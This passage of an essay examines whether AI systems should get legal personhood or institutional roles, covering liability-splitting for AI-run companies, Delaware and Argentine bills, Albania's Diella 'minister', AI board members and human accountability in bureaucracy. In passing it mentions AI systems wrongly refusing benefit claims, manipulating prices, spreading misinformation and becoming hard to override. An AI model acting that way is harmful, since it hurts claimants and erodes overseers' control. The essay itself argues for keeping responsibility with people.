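Splitting the business also gives the owner less reason to prevent harm. Suppose each AI agent has a 1% chance per year of causing $5 million of harm, and a $20,000 yearly check would remove the risk. For a single company, the expected loss from each agent is $50,000 a year, so the check is worth buying. Once the business is split, the owner can lose only the $100,000 in that agent's company. The expected loss falls to $1,000 a year, so the check is no longer worth buying for the owner.

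Second, Zucca argues that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can affect all of them at once. If a shared defect led all 100 AI agents to cause $5 million of harm each, the total would be $500 million. Even if a court could reach the owner's entire $10 million, the victims would recover only 2%. Preventing this depends mostly on the model's developer, who under current rules bears only a small part of the harm that the model's defects cause.

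Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such a lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would need to keep nearly all the loss that the companies using its model couldn't pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear all the harm its defects cause.

Capital rules borrowed from insurance wouldn't be enough either. Under a 99.5% standard, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared failure with a 0.1% chance per year falls within that 0.5%, so a firm would need roughly the same capital whether or not it prevented the failure. The rule would therefore give the firm little incentive to prevent it.

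Zucca still thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if courts could combine the assets of companies under common control, and if developers paid for harm from defective models and held capital for that purpose. In the example, the first reform would fully compensate the victims of a single faulty AI agent, but the victims of a shared defect would need the second. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are agents. A hundred companies that each owned one vending machine would raise the first problem too, if they were as cheap to set up and run.

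### What lawmakers have done

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a future status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have made them responsible for making good any damage they caused. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that the aim was to give victims somebody to claim against when no human was specifically at fault, not to give robots human-like rights. The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and European lawmakers concentrated on the liability of makers and users.

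Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho and Utah are among them, and their laws also rule out personhood for animals and for natural features such as rivers. Markovic notes that these bans would do little to stop machine corporations, because the legal person would be an ordinary company run by software. Under a California law in effect since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own.

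Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a new type of company managed by an AI agent. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" that could sue and be sued in its own name. The company would have exactly one owner, either a human being or an ordinary Delaware business. Supporters see the proposal as a trial that would help people learn how such businesses operate, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the new form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

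The draft would protect the owner from liability for what the company did, as long as the company had adequate capital. The owner would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or by knowingly letting it do business outside its stated purpose. If the owner should have known about business outside that purpose, they would also be liable for it.

Zucca's argument suggests looking closely at the capital test, because the test applies to each company separately. Allowing only one owner per company doesn't limit how many companies one owner may have. But the draft requires enough capital for each company's business, so a court might decide that $100,000 was too little for a company that could easily cause $5 million of harm. The owner would also have to add money whenever the capital became inadequate, and creditors could enforce this duty. The duty might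 make the owner pay for a large accident, but another clause says that owners aren't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

An artificial intelligence company would also have to dissolve if it no longer had an owner. The draft would therefore forbid the arrangement in Leibo's example, at least for companies that register. By early December the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee but had not become law.

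Argentina's government would go further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported in July that the government had sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. The corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, and it wouldn't need any human shareholders. Existing Argentine law requires a company's members to be human beings or legal persons that humans represent, according to the newspaper El Cronista.

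Even so, the bill keeps some humans involved. The version with the most autonomy resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose rules run as code on a blockchain. Stanciuc cites legal analyses that found this version would still need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

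If the words "at formation" limit the promoter's liability to obligations from that period, someone whom the company harms five years later may have no human being to claim against. The representative might sign documents for the company without having to pay its debts. Markovic still described the plan as a proposal in December 2026.

### Persons without agency and agents without personhood

Delaware's draft shows how the law can assign knowledge and intention without investigating a mind. It defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals without routine human supervision. Courts would presume that the AI agent knew any fact it held or could derive from its training. They would also presume that it intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

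If the benefits system managed such a company, a court would presume that it knew about the employer's letter and, if the consequence was foreseeable, that it intended the café worker to fall behind on her rent. She wouldn't have to show that it pursued goals or had anything like a belief. This may be a sensible way to help victims prove their case, but it isn't evidence that the system intended anything.

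An agent can also lack legal personhood. A crow that bends a wire to reach food is a good candidate for agency, but it can't own property. The law of slavery treated human beings, who were agents in every sense, as property. American courts also punished enslaved people for crimes, so the law imposed duties on them while denying them almost every right. Giving a ship duties without rights is unobjectionable because a ship has no interests to neglect. Doing the same to an AI system would be much harder to defend if it turned out to be a moral patient.

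## Should AI systems be given a part in institutions?

Whether an AI system should be given a role in an institution depends on the role, and showing that the system is an agent does little to settle the question. An institution can take a system's advice, let it decide some cases, count its vote or appoint it to an office, and each of these needs a different justification. The argument from functional agency does not distinguish between these roles, because its last step goes straight from "this system is an actor" to "institutions should recognise or include it".

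### Four degrees of participation

An adviser gives views that others can ignore. A delegate makes decisions that take effect without anyone approving each one, under authority that the institution limits and can withdraw. A voter has a vote that colleagues must count but can outvote. An office-holder has the continuing powers and duties of a position.

| Degree | In the benefits office | Real case |
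|---|---|---|
| Advising | The AI agent recommends and the clerk decides | An AI observer on a company board in Abu Dhabi |
| Deciding under delegation | It pays or refuses claims without a signature | The algorithm that set UK exam grades in 2020 |
| Voting | It has one of five votes on the office's rules | An AI board member in Kazakhstan |
| Holding office | It replaces the manager | None clearly, though Albania has an AI "minister" |

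International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi company, announced in 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend board meetings as a non-voting observer. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member that would have a vote.

A higher degree of participation doesn't always mean more influence. On a board of five, a vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. An adviser has far more influence than that if a clerk nearly always signs off on its recommendations. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a UK system that was only supposed to flag possible benefit fraud. It flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to object because the staff they dealt with relied on the system too.

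Delegation is reversible, at least in principle. When exams were cancelled during the pandemic, the UK government used an algorithm to grade students, and it marked down those from disadvantaged schools because of their schools' past results. After a public outcry, the government replaced it with teachers' assessments, which was possible because teachers could still do the job. An office that has let its experienced clerks go can't reverse a decision to delegate so easily.

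### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would be minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the job as overseeing public tenders and independently assessing every bid, with the aim of ending corruption. A week later, the government had Diella address parliament. The German broadcaster DW reported that a digital figure in traditional costume appeared on the screens and a synthetic voice said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function."

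That is close to a slogan for the functional account of agency, but the presidential decrees are much more modest. JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that they make Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". After two weeks, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. It compared the announcement with earlier attempts to bring AI into politics, such as a Russian YouTuber's 2017 petition to put a virtual assistant on the presidential ballot.

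Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It also said that using AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

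The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court describing Diella, the virtual minister, as a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. The court considered Diella a tool for processing data in public tenders, not a minister or a ministry. So Diella holds no office despite its title, and at most it gives information to officeholders.

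The decrees remain in force, mainly because the court found that it couldn't review them. They were addressed only to the prime minister and didn't lay down general rules. The members of parliament also hadn't shown that the decrees infringed any of their own powers. Two dissenting judges would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

Under the ruling, the constitutional rules on who may become a minister, and on which other roles a minister may hold, don't apply to Diella, because it isn't a person. That exemption makes sense for a tool, but a government that calls a tool a minister can give the tool's outputs some of a minister's prestige without anyone having to pass the checks a new minister would face.

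Replacing a human minister with software wouldn't remove human interests from the tenders, because people still have to build the software, choose its data and maintain it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (September 2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders.

### A fourth actor and an independent director

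*The Digital Gorilla* makes the most developed case for recognising AI systems as actors. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise lawmakers for treating AI as a product in one law, as infrastructure in another and as an online platform in a third. Product rules focus on when a system reaches the market, and data-protection rules on individual complaints, so no one is responsible for assessing how much power a system has gained overall. They therefore map how each of four actors (states, companies, people and AI systems) can check the others. A state can ban an AI system or require a kill switch, a company can limit what its system can do, and people can refuse to use it. They also suggest expiry dates for AI systems introduced in an emergency, and review boards that can withdraw permission.

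These are mostly ways to restrain AI systems. The map also lists what AI systems can do to the other three actors, including manipulating prices, displacing workers and undermining governments through misinformation. Nobody would defend these as an AI system's rightful contribution to the balance of power. Some of the entries for companies, such as capturing their regulators, are just as hard to defend. The map is useful for seeing who has power over whom, but it doesn't show who should have it.

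The proposed checks are also in tension with the test for being an actor, which requires a system to be hard to bypass or override. If the benefits office gave the clerk enough time to read each file and he overruled the AI agent whenever it was wrong, the agent would be less of an actor. Being an actor in this sense is therefore partly a sign that people have lost control, and it would be strange to respond by offering the system a vote. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't propose one, and they describe AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that design, use and rely on these systems.

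The argument for AI directors comes closer to supporting a real seat on the board. Companies often want some directors who are independent of the managers and will ask them difficult questions. But an independent director may have known the chief executive for twenty years and may need his support to be reappointed. Suppose the chief executive proposes paying $40 million for his brother-in-law's firm. His old friends on the board may be reluctant to ask for a second valuation. A program could compare the price with 200 similar sales and report that it is a third too high, without being influenced by friendship. Some company law scholars therefore think a machine might meet the ideal of independence better than well-connected people do.

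I'd expect a machine to do better than an old friend here only if the chief executive doesn't control it.

That condition is hard to meet if the managers buy the system, choose its data and write its instructions. They might then remove an objection by changing a sentence in the prompt, which is easier than replacing a director. Shareholders could reduce this problem by having an outside auditor choose and configure the system, although the auditor and the vendor may have their own interests.

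Even a well-protected system may not need a vote. The report on the price is just as useful to the board if the program that produced it can't vote. Giving the program a vote helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the other members. If three directors each get one decision in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Three copies of one model with the same individual error rate, which always make the same mistakes, are wrong 10% of the time. So a machine that makes different mistakes from the directors could improve a board's decisions, but a second copy of it would add nothing.

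### Why responsibility might have to stay with people

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, welcome AI in public offices but hold that humans must bear all responsibility. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials follow rules and answer to superiors, who connect them to elected politicians. This works partly because officials care about their pay, rank and freedom, so the threat of losing these influences what they do.

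An AI system can respond to penalties too, if somebody designs it that way. But its operator can switch off the response, delete the memory of a penalty, or give the system a different aim overnight. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that an AI system can't be a link in the chain of responsibility. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious. They add that even a system with fixed motives of its own would be a poor colleague for human officials, because digital systems can grow and change on a scale people can't match.

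They also warn about "ethics sinks", which are responsibility gaps that people overlook because they mistakenly treat something as a moral agent. For example, the benefits office might answer the café worker's complaint by writing that "the AI caseworker made an error and has been retrained". If everyone accepted that answer, nobody would ask who had set the deadline or cut the clerk's reading time.

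Their framework requires an office to keep clear and fair human lines of accountability, make sure people can verify what the system produces, and use AI only where it doesn't undermine the office's legitimacy or long-term stability. The people who answer for a decision must have real discretion as well as something to lose, because without discretion they are a "moral crumple zone", blamed for outcomes they had little control over.

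The requirement about stability rests on an argument about democracy. Suppose a minister secretly orders the benefits offices to refuse claims from a district that voted against him. Among 300 clerks, a few would probably object or tell a journalist, because officials differ in their moral outlook. A single AI system could carry out the order in every office by the evening. Developers could train the system to refuse unlawful orders, but much would depend on how they defined "unlawful", and the minister could look for a more obedient system. Losing the check that clerks provide seems a better reason for limiting delegation than the risk of errors, because it would still apply to a system that never made one.

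Schmitz and Bryson are less convincing on verification. They argue that people can always check a system's work as long as humans can understand what goes into a bureaucracy and what comes out. The café worker's file was understandable, but the clerk missed the letter because he had only four minutes and a summary. A proper check would have taken about as long as handling the claim himself. Checking a sample of files would take less time and show how often the system is wrong, but it wouldn't catch every wrongful refusal.

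### Governing and completing a task

Schmitz and Bryson compare AI in a public office to muscles and ligaments because it increases what the office can do without setting the office's goals or choosing between disputed policies. The comparison depends on a distinction between completing a task and governing. A system can perform a life-and-death task without having any say over what people should aim for. A passenger in a self-driving car trusts it with her life, but she chooses the destination and the legislature sets the speed limit. In the benefits office, checking whether a claim meets the rules is a task, while deciding the rules is part of governing.

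The line is harder to draw when the rules are vague. If they require "adequate evidence of income", whoever handles the claims has to decide whether an employer's letter is adequate. A clerk who gets this wrong affects the claims on his desk, while a system that handles every claim in the city has in effect made a rule, one that nobody voted for and the council may not know about. The claimant also can't go elsewhere, unlike the passenger, who can take a bus if she doesn't trust the car. So completing enough tasks can amount to governing, unless someone regularly reviews how the system decides doubtful cases and has the authority to change it.

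### From being an actor to having a seat

If the benefits system is an agent on a functional account, whether that is a reason to include it depends on what it pursues. A mining company that wants a permit is plausibly a group agent, and the planning committee needs to know what it wants. But because the company is pursuing the permit, its directors shouldn't sit on the committee. The committee's groundwater map pursues nothing, so it has no conflict of interest. Agency can therefore be a reason to watch something more closely, to make it declare its aims, or to exclude it from the decision.

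Institutions usually justify giving someone a part on grounds such as their stake in the decision, their competence, their accountability, or the consent of the governed, rather than on the grounds that they have agency.

Tenants sit on housing boards because they have a stake in the boards' decisions, which affect their homes. A system can pursue a goal without having a stake in this sense. A chess program pursues a win, but losing doesn't appear to be bad for it. An infant has a great deal at stake in a custody hearing but can pursue hardly any goals there, so an adult speaks for the child. If an AI system turned out to be a moral patient, it would have a claim to similar protection regardless of how well it planned.

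If anything with goals has an interest in achieving them, whether or not it feels anything, then functional agency brings at least a small stake. The manager could then create a stakeholder by writing a prompt, reverse its interests by rewriting the prompt, and run a thousand copies. An institution that counted such interests equally with the tenants' would give a great deal of power to whoever wrote the prompts.

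**Competence.** Functional agency contributes most to competence. A system that can notice a missing document, work out how to get it and try again when the first attempt fails is more useful than one that can't. But competence doesn't require agency, since a blood test can be very accurate without pursuing anything. Agency can also make a system less suitable. If the benefits system's actual goal is to close files, some claimants may do worse as it gets better at closing them.

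Competence is a good reason to take someone's advice and sometimes a good reason to delegate to them, but it is a weaker reason to give them a vote on what an institution should value. For example, tax accountants know more about tax than most people do, but they still get one vote each when a tax rise is on the ballot.

An AI system that pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour might explain its recommendations and improve after criticism, which would meet part of Bovens's definition of accountability. The definition also includes facing consequences, which is harder for an AI system to meet. If Schmitz and Bryson are right, a penalty affects an AI system only for as long as its operator allows, so a tribunal that wanted to change the system's behaviour would do better to penalise the operator.

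Not everyone who takes part in an institution is accountable in this way. Jurors don't have to give reasons for a verdict, and voters don't answer to anybody for how they vote, so a lack of accountability doesn't rule out every role. But jurors and voters have a part because they are members of the community that has to live with the result. An AI system that was neither accountable nor a member of that community would have little to support its claim to a role.

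**Consent.** Whether voters have given something a role, and can take it away again, doesn't depend on whether it is an agent. When two candidates in a British election tie, the returning officer draws lots to decide the winner. The lot has no goals or judgement, but its result is binding because the law authorises it. A general who seizes the parliament building is an agent but has no authority to govern.

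This leaves open the possibility of an electorate knowingly giving an AI system real power. If the system performed well and voters could remove it at the next election, they wouldn't obviously be making a mistake about democracy, even if they were taking a serious risk. A permanent handover would be different, because later voters couldn't withdraw from it. Unlike voters in either case, people mostly hand authority to AI systems by default, because accepting an output is convenient, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out.

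The inference therefore fails if "recognise or include" means giving the system a seat. It is stronger if "recognise" means taking the system's goals into account. An office that uses a goal-directed system has good reason to write down its goal, test what else it does to reach that goal, and name someone who can stop it. A supporter of the functional account can accept this and still rightly say that agency matters for institutions, though it matters much more to how closely they should supervise a system than to whether the system deserves a say.

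### What the benefits office could do

The office has good reason to keep the AI agent as an adviser if the advice is accurate and the clerk can check it. The summary should list every document in the file, including any the AI agent didn't use, so that the clerk doesn't miss something like an employer's letter.

Delegating some decisions might also help claimants. Suppose the AI agent recommends paying 45 of the afternoon's 60 claims and refusing 15. If the office let it approve the 45 payments, the clerk could spend his four hours on the refusals. That would give him 16 minutes for each file, and reading one properly takes about 15. He would sign fewer decisions but have real control over the ones that could make someone lose their home. The office would have to accept some mistaken payments, a colleague would need to check a sample of the agent's approvals, and the manager would have to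 answer for the unsigned payments. Under those conditions, the arrangement seems compatible with Schmitz and Bryson's framework, and it is probably safer than asking one clerk to sign everything.

Giving the AI agent a vote on the office's rules is harder to justify. Suppose a committee of five is deciding whether to accept employers' letters without payslips. The agent could usefully report how many of last year's letters turned out to be false. But it has no evident stake in the decision, the city's voters haven't given it a mandate, and the manager writes its instructions. If the manager also sits on the committee, giving the agent a vote would come close to giving him a second vote.

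Making the AI system head of the office would be even worse. An appeals tribunal needs somebody it can summon, question and hold to a promise, and the manager would still choose the system's goals even though the system held the title. If the committee has an empty seat, the café worker has a much better claim to it, because she knows what happens when an employer doesn't issue payslips and the committee's decisions affect her.
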